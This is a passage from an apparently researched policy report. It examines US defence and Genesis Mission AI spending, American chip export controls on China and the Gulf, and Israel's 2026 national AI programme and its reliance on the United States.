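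The other $53.6 billion, like the rest of the $102.5 billion, is part of a separate $350 billion package. The administration wants Republicans to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by a simple majority. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported on 12 November that it was unclear whether enough Republicans would vote for it. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He added that any bill that did pass would have to be smaller and cover what operations in Venezuela and Iran had already cost, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Funding for a future contest with China therefore has to compete with the cost of those operations.

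Senators have put some of the package into their version of the ordinary budget. The additions include $3 billion for DAWG, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*.

These numbers bear on whether there is an arms race. Scharre's estimate of about 1 per cent, which he gave Rodriguez in October 2025, is close to the share requested for 2026 and far too small to produce the growth in Wallace's test. The 2027 request is nearly large enough. The growth rate in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion, and $102.5 billion is almost 10 per cent of that. If Congress approved the whole request, Scharre's argument from the size of the budget would be much weaker. Wallace's test might still not be met, because the Pentagon would spend some of the money over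 several years and the test also requires China to be arming at a similar pace because of the United States.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The mission uses a Department of Energy platform that gives researchers shared data, computing power and AI tools. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

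The Genesis Mission's published goals cover most of science, whereas the Manhattan Project had one aim. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists work on childhood cancer, the electricity grid and astronomy, along with faster design of nuclear weapon components. Few of the officials it quotes mention rivals. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, spoke of winning "the global race for AI", but the health officials talked about chronic disease.

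The $5 billion in the title is the total committed by more than 15 agencies, and some of it depends on future budgets. The Pentagon, for instance, promised over $200 million for 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027, according to Skinner. The awards so far are much smaller. IFP, a think tank, counts $320 million for the platform and $294 million for research teams, and says most of this came from the Energy Department's regular annual budget. Companies and other partners pledged another $800 million, but according to Department of Energy (2026), that sum includes computing credits and access to AI models, which may cost the donors less than their stated value.

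The administration has asked for $1.2 billion in 2027 for new AI supercomputers at the Energy Department, FedScoop reports. The same budget would cut the department's Office of Science, a major funder of basic research, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. That $1.11 billion cut is nearly as large as the supercomputer request. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat who supports the mission, had already complained that earlier cuts and cancelled grants would harm it, AIP reported.

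So far, the mission has redirected more research money than it has added. Federal AI research as a whole shows a similar pattern. The National Security Commission on AI asked for $40 billion in 2021. Agencies spent $3.1 billion in 2023 and received just under $3 billion for 2024, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research.

Some government help hardly appears in a budget. The Action Plan promised faster approval for AI infrastructure, which costs the Treasury little but can be worth a great deal to a company waiting to build a data centre. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Biden also wanted the industry to expand but attached conditions, and that Trump removed them. If officials speed up a permit by skipping a review that would have protected people near the site, the harm falls mainly on those people.

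### Why companies invest

Companies tend to cite China when addressing the government. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that told Trump "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI made a similar appeal in its comments on the Action Plan, but according to the AI Now Institute, it had also threatened to relocate if the American government did not support it enough. Such a threat makes it unlikely that OpenAI's main purpose was to keep the United States ahead of China.

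Ordinary commercial motives explain most of the data-centre spending. A company that expects people to pay for its models needs computers to run them, regardless of competition with China. It also fears losing those customers to other American companies. These motives are enough to explain Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Rivalry with China may still help companies build faster, because it makes permits and public contracts easier to obtain.

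National security matters more to defence technology firms, since governments are their main customers. US and European defence technology start-ups raised about $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024, according to estimates cited by Chatham House. Private investment in defence as a whole exceeded $48 billion that year. Newer firms such as Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany now compete with established contractors. Chatham House attributes much of this growth to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which showed how useful cheap drones are in battle. The war provided the strongest evidence for buying drones, although the Pentagon presented Replicator as a response to China.

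Large technology companies have benefited too. Their Pentagon contracts between 2018 and 2022 were worth an estimated $53 billion, according to Chatham House. Chipmakers would probably receive a good part of the $46 billion for computing centres if Congress approved it. Nvidia also encourages other countries to build their own "sovereign AI", which creates more customers for its chips. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so energy suppliers should also gain, though mostly from private construction rather than the defence budget. Genesis money has gone mainly to researchers. Of the 278 projects selected in July 2026, universities lead 168 and companies only 19, according to GovCon Wire.

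### Comparing American and Chinese spending

Wang warned members of the House Armed Services Committee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Private investment, however, appears to be higher in the United States. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, according to Transformer. That is less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Wang's claim could still be true if he was counting public money.

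The choice of what to count can reverse a comparison even within one budget. By the Pentagon's own count, its request for AI in 2025 was $1.8 billion. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, a market analysis for government contractors, searched the same budget for keywords and found $20.9 billion in programmes related to AI. Suppose a rival army reports that it spends $6 billion:

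- Against $1.8 billion, the rival spends 3.3 times as much as the United States.
- Against $20.9 billion, the United States spends 3.5 times as much as the rival.

An American general who wants a larger budget will prefer the first comparison, and a general in the rival army will prefer the second. If each government believes its own general, both will spend more.

Chinese totals are harder still to interpret. Beijing does not publish a breakdown of its military spending on AI. Under its policy of "civil–military fusion", it expects private companies to help modernise the army, so the same research may be both commercial and military. Many Chinese investment funds mix state and private capital. Engineers' wages are also lower in China, so a dollar pays for more work there.

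Spending is also a better measure of effort than of success. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Transformer that while American companies invest heavily in data centres, Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train a good model will seem to be falling behind if judged by investment. American companies clearly invest far more than Chinese ones, but the available figures do not show which government spends more.

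### What public money buys

Defenders of public spending say it pays for things that private investors would not. The internet and GPS grew out of government contracts, as Chatham House notes, and only later found commercial uses. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the bill by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and argues that companies will expand production only if they can count on steady orders.

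This argument is stronger for some AI projects than for others. Hundreds of rare childhood cancers each have too few patients to attract much investment, and no private customer wants software that traces the debris of a nuclear explosion. But private companies are already building large computing centres. The Pentagon argues that it should own some because buying chips piecemeal is inefficient and its work needs dedicated systems. That may be true, but these are reasons of cost and control, not evidence that the market has failed to build such centres.

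The senators also doubt that one-time packages are a good way to pay for defence. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous one in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half the money. If delay is as dangerous as the administration says, an annual budget that the Pentagon can spend sooner would be better than a larger sum that it spends later.

Critics worry that the rivalry gives AI companies political protection as well as money. The AI Now Institute argues that the race with China has made the largest AI firms "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". If investors expect the government to rescue such a firm, they can take greater risks with it, because they would keep the profits while taxpayers covered some of the losses. This is a prediction about a future crisis, but AI Now has more direct evidence that appeals to the race protect companies from regulation,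 since opponents of a federal data protection law and of antitrust bills in 2022 both used them.

Scrutiny of the public money is also a concern. The Pentagon failed its ninth audit in November 2026 and does not expect clean accounts until 2028. It could not readily list what it was buying with $1.8 billion, and it now wants more than fifty times that amount.

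## Chip export controls and the sorting of countries into allies and adversaries

A government that believes it is in an AI race can spend more or try to slow its rival. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China by restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

Chips are better suited to export controls than most of the AI stack. Inspectors can count them, developers of frontier models need tens of thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of these. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can regulate a sale from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre.

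### How a licence rule works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip rules. The rules start from a performance threshold, and a chip below it usually needs no licence. The main measure of performance is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs almost 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

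For chips above the threshold, the rules depend on the destination and on where the buyer is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups, and the chip rules mainly concern three of them: D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under an American arms embargo, including China). In May 2026, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Without that provision, a Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in a country such as Ireland.

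Whether an exporter gets a licence depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits. Officials can open or close a market by switching from one policy to the other, without changing the threshold or the list of countries.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale, and BIS can bar a company from exporting at all.

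### From China to the whole world

The rule of 7 October 2022, revised a year later, covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). A chip needed a licence for export to China if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data more slowly and so needed no licence.

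In the October 2023 revision, BIS dropped the test for connection speed and added one for performance relative to the chip's area. It also extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, because chips could reach China through other countries. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to stay within the new limits. The H20 calculated much more slowly but kept a fast memory, which makes it useful for running models, since that often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed.

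A week before leaving office, Biden's officials proposed to license advanced chips worldwide. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced what became known as the AI diffusion rule. It also covered the weights of certain closed models, and it ran to more than 48,000 words in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, described three tiers:

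- The United States and a short list of allies, including Britain, Germany and Canada, would face no restrictions.
- About 150 countries, among them Israel, Poland, Mexico, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), could buy chips only within limits on total computing power.
- The countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could buy none.

Israel was in the middle tier, as Calcalist and Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* (2025) both report. Ynetnews' *Israeli companies to suffer under new US restrictions on semiconductor sales* put Israel in the "third tier", but that can't be right in the usual numbering, because the third tier was for countries under a US arms embargo, and Israel is not under one.

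The decision was a setback for Israel, which had needed no licence for these chips under the 2023 rule. BIS listed Israel in the missile-technology group, but also in A:6, a group of partner countries that the rule exempted. The Innovation Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, held an emergency meeting, and Ynetnews' *Left out of the future* reported the members' dismay. The article also called Israel's position in AI "far from stellar".

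Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* identified several projects at risk, including a private server farm and a publicly funded supercomputer with 1,000 processors. The defence ministry might suffer too, though special agreements between the United States and Israel could soften the effect. The supercomputer might well have gone ahead, because the White House had said that orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced processors would need no licence. The risk was greater for large commercial data centres.

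Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the best technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Critics doubted that partners would agree. A commentary at the time, *U.S. Moves to Expand AI Export Restrictions*, predicted that developers outside the top tier might work more with one another and rely less on American technology.

The AI diffusion rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its main requirements, the Trump administration told its officers not to enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to repeal the rule formally and write a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS took 18 months to do so. In the meantime, the regulations still required a licence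 for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS enforced this only for certain countries and companies.

### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

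The next reversal concerned a much stronger product. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that this followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. On 15 January 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies on both counts. Exporters had to meet several conditions:

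- American customers must not wait longer for their chips because of the sale, and it must not take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

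BIS justified the change by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". American officials had defended the original restrictions on similar grounds. The conditions guarantee American buyers priority and a larger supply, which partly explains how a sale to China could fit that aim. They do little to address the concern that a Chinese developer with 100,000 more H200s can train better models.

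The US government also stood to collect money from Nvidia's H200 sales to China. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could charge a 25 per cent tariff on them. Opponents of the sales wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power. Huang replied that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

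The United States approved the sale of large numbers of AI chips to China. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish confidential licence data. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals took six months. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales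 faster.

Far fewer chips arrived. Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in July, with officials in both Washington and Beijing scrutinising the trade, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. China also required import licences. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

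Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at an assumed $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, or about a ninth of the number BIS had approved. A 25 per cent tariff on the full amount would have brought the government $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume.

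### Smuggling, rented computers and the Senate hearing

A Chinese company that can't legally buy a restricted chip can still get one through smugglers or rent computing power from a data centre abroad. Mast's committee said some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

Huang had to answer for this at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. He had resigned as chief executive in November, after reports about his personal conduct, and returned less than two weeks later. Some of the reports concerned a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

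Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and was strengthening its safeguards. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

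His admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is or what Nvidia knew. His earlier private interview with House investigators may not help much with either question. It lasted more than 11 hours, and by the committees' count he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

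Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the opening statements of the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren. Scott said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence," whatever term people preferred for China. Warren wants much stricter regulation of AI at home, but she agreed with Scott that the Chinese military must not get American chips. Export controls are the rare case in which people who frame AI as a race ask for more rules. Warren accused Huang of lying to justify his sales and the administration of allowing them.

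Two weeks earlier, the administration had moved to restrict chip rental. Its new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips that an exporter knows will go into a data centre providing large-scale computing to companies from China, other D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already provide this much computing to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

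The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts qualifying American companies in those countries and repeals most of the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals could be challenged. Companies can comment until January 2027.

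The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes its own rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Given the reports about Kessler, the White House may have lost confidence in the bureau, although neither has said so.

### Who counts as an adversary

US law has several lists of adversaries, each used only for its own purpose, although American politicians speak of "our adversaries" as if there were one agreed list.

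| Legal list | Who is on it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's "foreign adversaries" | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Nicolás Maduro | Restricting deals in information and communications technology |
| Justice Department's "countries of concern" | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | Keeping Americans' personal data from foreign governments |
| Country group D:5 | About twenty countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and Haiti | Arms embargo, and the strictest chip controls |
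| H200 rule, January 2026 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | Declaring who will use exported chips remotely |
| Comprehensive sanctions | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine | Banning nearly all trade |

In the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, the Commerce Department's list includes Maduro himself, while the Justice Department's list in the eCFR includes the state of Venezuela. The commerce secretary can change the Commerce Department's list at any time without consulting the public. Haiti is in group D:5 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* because of an arms embargo, though it is not considered a competitor in AI. Cambodia left the group in 2026 because the State Department had lifted the arms embargo on it, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security notice.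 The State Department's decision was unrelated to chips, but it eased the chip rules for Cambodian companies.

Cuba, Iran and North Korea are on every list in the table. China, the rival in nearly every speech about the AI race, is not on the last list, which covers comprehensive sanctions. These sanctions apply to only a handful of places (Gibson Dunn, 2026), and China is too large a trading partner to add easily.

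A country can be a close military partner of the United States and still face American restrictions on what it may buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's country table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021), listed Israel in the groups for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns.

### Pax Silica and the Gulf

The Trump administration responded to Biden's tiers with Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI, from minerals and energy to data centres. Nine countries attended its launch in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. According to JNS's *Israel joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to shape global AI economy*, they promised to strengthen supply chains, invest together and protect sensitive technology from hostile actors.

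Joining may help a country to negotiate, but the participants' promises concern cooperation and do not exempt anyone from American export law. Israel, which later signed its own AI statement with the United States, appeared to gain status by joining. Calcalist's *From yellow list to gold club* claimed that everything the AI industry needs, from silicon wafers to frontier models, could now move between members "without export barriers or licensing restrictions". Later events contradict that claim. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, which was at the launch, and the UAE needed a separate regulation to get easier access.

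The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, a month after attending its launch. Almheiri (2026), in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, reports that 35 countries signed a joint statement at the group's second summit in June, though signing did not make a country a member. Almheiri is the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington and has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

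The Gulf states have money, energy and land for data centres but depend on American chips. American officials want Gulf investment but worry that China will get the chips or access to them. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI, and advanced chips arrived a year later. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, runs a monitoring system that, according to Almheiri, lets American partners continuously track where the chips are in use. G42 and American firms are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

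In July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed the UAE from two restricted groups and gave its government, including the armed forces, access to advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 got the same access until April 2027, by which time they must become American companies or apply again to keep it. Eight American firms, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, may also supply their UAE data centres without a licence. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, as do buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which remain in the missile-technology group.

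BIS justified this favour mainly on the grounds of Iran rather than China, citing decades of joint work against Iran and its allies and the UAE's "key role" in the American operation against Iran in 2026. It also mentioned over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The UAE, which Biden's officials had put in the middle tier partly for fear of leaks to China, thus moved up because of its help against Iran and its investment.

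### What the controls achieved

Outside estimates suggest that China has much less computing power than the United States. In 2025, researchers working with Epoch AI found that American sites had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a worldwide sample of AI supercomputers, and Chinese sites about 15 per cent. The sample covered only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners had reasons not to disclose their computing power.

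Chinese production was also small at that point. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year. BIS later approved sales of more than four times that many American chips in six months. But Chinese production was growing. By August 2026, James said that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market and that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia.

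Chinese developers were catching up in AI models even though they had fewer chips. The narrowing gap that Abiri cites dates from 2024 and early 2025, when the controls of 2022 and 2023 were both in force. Chinese developers may have narrowed it through more efficient methods, stockpiled or smuggled chips, rented computers, or distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

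Defenders of the controls say they slowed China's progress. The controls forced many Chinese developers to use weaker hardware, and without them the gap might have closed sooner or reversed. The requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China, along with smuggling, suggest that buyers still preferred American chips to domestic ones. Defenders can also point out that China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so it would have built up its own industry even without the controls.

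Critics reply that the controls sped up that work by sending Chinese chipmakers the customers that Sacks wanted Nvidia to keep. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports this view. Chinese officials rationed the H200, which a government that simply lacked chips would have welcomed. China could manage with fewer H200s, or at least its officials thought protecting domestic producers was worth some delay to the country's AI developers.

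Both accounts may be correct over different periods. The controls could leave China with fewer chips in the 2020s but a stronger chip industry afterwards. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether AGI arrives suddenly within a few years.

Frequent US reversals probably undermined both strategies. Chinese developers got some advanced chips, which weakened the restrictions, but they could not count on getting more. A company planning a data centre in 2027 has seen Washington restrict the H20 and then allow it, and H200 sales begin and stop within a year. It has good reason to buy a slower Chinese chip that will still be available when it needs to expand.

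## Israel's national AI programme and its partnership with the United States

Israel needs American chips, cloud services and AI models, so much of its AI policy concerns how far to rely on the United States. In June 2026 the government approved a national programme meant to make the country more self-reliant. Since July 2025 it has also signed a series of agreements that tie it more closely to Washington.

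### Strong companies, few computers

Technology companies produce about 17 per cent of Israel's output and more than half of its exports, according to *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy from the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds industrial research. Israel has more AI specialists per person than any other country, but the total number is small, and universities do not have enough staff to train many more.

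Israel also has few AI chips. Its national supercomputer, run by the cloud company Nebius, has about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The state subsidises researchers and start-ups to use about 1,000 of them. ByteDance and Tencent may each have had permission to buy up to 25 times as many H200s.

The Jerusalem Post attributes this weakness partly to geography, since Israel has little spare land or energy for data centres. Israel's success in cybersecurity is also a poor guide to AI. Private firms led in cybersecurity and the government followed, but large AI projects need early public investment, and the government is slow to start new projects. The army's intelligence units trained many people for the cybersecurity industry, but they do not yet produce AI specialists on the same scale.

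Renting computers from foreign companies carries risks. A provider can restrict military uses of its services, and the Innovation Authority notes that Microsoft has done so. A war could damage the undersea cables that connect Israel to data centres abroad. The US government could also put new conditions on chip exports, as the Biden administration did when it placed Israel in the middle tier of its export rules.

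### The National AI Directorate

In October 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a brigadier general in the reserves, to lead a new National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. The directorate writes the national AI strategy, advises ministries on regulation and is supposed to develop "'supercomputing' capabilities under Israeli sovereignty", as The Jerusalem Post reported at the time. It began with 20 posts and NIS 120 million (about $40 million).

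Until then, several bodies had shared responsibility for AI, including the Innovation Authority, the defence ministry's research arm and the council that funds universities. They cooperated through a voluntary forum called TELEM. An office close to the prime minister is more likely to get ministries to work together. Netanyahu had also set up a cyber directorate in his office a decade earlier, and he often cites Israel's success in cyber as proof that it can succeed in AI.

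The cyber directorate had problems that the new body may share. It spent years arguing with the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, over who was responsible for what. In more than a decade it has never persuaded the Knesset to put its powers into law, so they rest on government decisions that a later government can easily change.

Netanyahu's office justified Askal's appointment by his "rich experience from the defense establishment". He had commanded Unit 9900, which analyses satellite and aerial images, and had led the army's digital modernisation. According to Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, he has never worked in the technology industry and has no scientific degree. Israeli governments have treated AI as a security matter for years. The first attempt at a national plan began in 2018 under the National Security Council, as a "critical component of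 Israel's national security", in the words of the State Comptroller of Israel. Isaac Ben-Israel and Jacob Nagel, who led two of the earlier attempts, are reserve generals like Askal.

### The 2026 programme and its budget

The directorate's programme is the fourth national AI plan since 2019. One dollar is worth about three shekels.

| Plan | Proposed budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, 2019 | NIS 10 billion | Dropped amid repeated elections |
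| Orna Berry, for TELEM, from late 2020 | NIS 5 billion | Government funded about NIS 1 billion |
| Nagel, 2025 | NIS 25 billion over five years | Directorate created, but most of the money not approved |
| Askal, 2026 | NIS 3 billion for 2026 | In progress |

Berry's reduced plan paid for part of the supercomputer and for research scholarships, so Globes is too harsh when it says the plans have had "no results to date". The Innovation Authority thinks the reduced plan also helped raise Israel from 47th to 14th place for government strategy in an international AI index between 2023 and 2025.

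The cabinet approved the new programme on 16 June 2026. Its aims include "technological independence", economic growth and a place among the world's leading countries in AI, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). Netanyahu launched it in August, and the directorate then gave more details of its projects:

- **Computing:** 100,000 advanced chips in Israel, with no date or public budget.
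- **Quantum computing:** a national quantum computer, based as far as possible on Israeli technology.
- **Physical AI:** a site for testing AI that controls machines such as robots and drones, with a hospital and a school among its buildings.
- **An applied institute:** a body to connect ministries, universities and companies, with a budget in the tens of millions of shekels.
- **People:** 30 hours of AI lessons a year for pupils in the eighth and ninth grades, and an effort to bring 100 scientists home. Three had agreed to return by August.

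The chips are by far the most expensive item. Globes puts the price of Nvidia's newest model at $135,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $13.5 billion, more than 13 times the directorate's budget for 2026. Officials reportedly expect to buy only 3,000 to 6,000 for the government and universities, at a cost of $405 million to $810 million, and hope private companies will buy most of the rest. Shahar Bracha, the directorate's deputy head, defends this approach in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Israel's AI sector*, arguing that a country as small as Israel is "bound to lose" if it tries to outspend the superpowers. Bracha says the state should instead encourage private investment and be an early customer.

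The 100,000 figure is therefore mostly a hope about what private companies will do. Those companies met an obstacle almost at once, when the electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for data centres in the summer of 2026 while it reconsidered its rules for four months. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, decided not to enter the Israeli market. The directorate said that Israel could supply two gigawatts, enough for most of the demand, but industry critics complained that it had reacted late.

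Government bodies also disagree about who should do what. The Innovation Authority already had a quantum programme and had requested proposals for its own quantum computer when the directorate issued a separate tender without a stated budget. An unnamed industry source told Globes that the duplication was "embarrassing potential foreign partners". Budget officials at the finance ministry doubted the plan too, and the ministry had already cut an increase the directorate expected. Askal told a Knesset committee in July that the programme needed about NIS 5 billion a year (Sharon Wrobel, *The Times of Israel*, in *Israel rolls out tender for national quantum computer*). That matches the yearly average in Nagel's plan but is well above the 2026 budget.

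The launch also came during an election campaign. Soon afterwards, Netanyahu's party, Likud, said an entrepreneur and television investor would be responsible for AI in the next government. The campaign gave ministers a reason to announce targets before they had agreed how to pay for them, though the projects may still be worthwhile.

### Winning without the largest models

At the launch, Netanyahu used the language of a race but did not name a rival that Israel had to beat. He said Israel should become a "global superpower" in AI and warned that countries that moved too slowly would "simply be left behind", according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu launches national AI program* (2026).

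His officials are more cautious about where Israel should compete. The Innovation Authority wants Israel to specialise in applications, equipment for data centres and physical AI, rather than imitate the great powers by "chasing leadership in a technological race it cannot win". It expects the United States to keep leading in large models and China in industrial use. By its count, 123 Israeli companies work on physical AI and have raised more than $12 billion. Askal made a similar argument in June 2026. He said that the great powers were in a "crazy-paced arms race" over research, energy and models, while everyone else was asking "what do we do with this tomorrow morning?", and that Israel's advantage lay in answering that question.

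This strategy assumes that good models will be cheap and widely available, so that Israeli companies can build products on models developed by others. In support, the Innovation Authority cites figures showing that the gap between the first and tenth models in a popular ranking fell from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent in a year. But it published its draft in April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos and let only selected organisations use it.

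### Regulation

Israel has preferred light regulation of AI. A government document from October 2022 found no need for an AI-specific law but left the question open for later, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*. The directorate wants enough rules to create order but not so many that they stifle innovation. This familiar economic argument does not depend on what an enemy might do, whereas American opponents of state AI laws often warn that such laws would help China.

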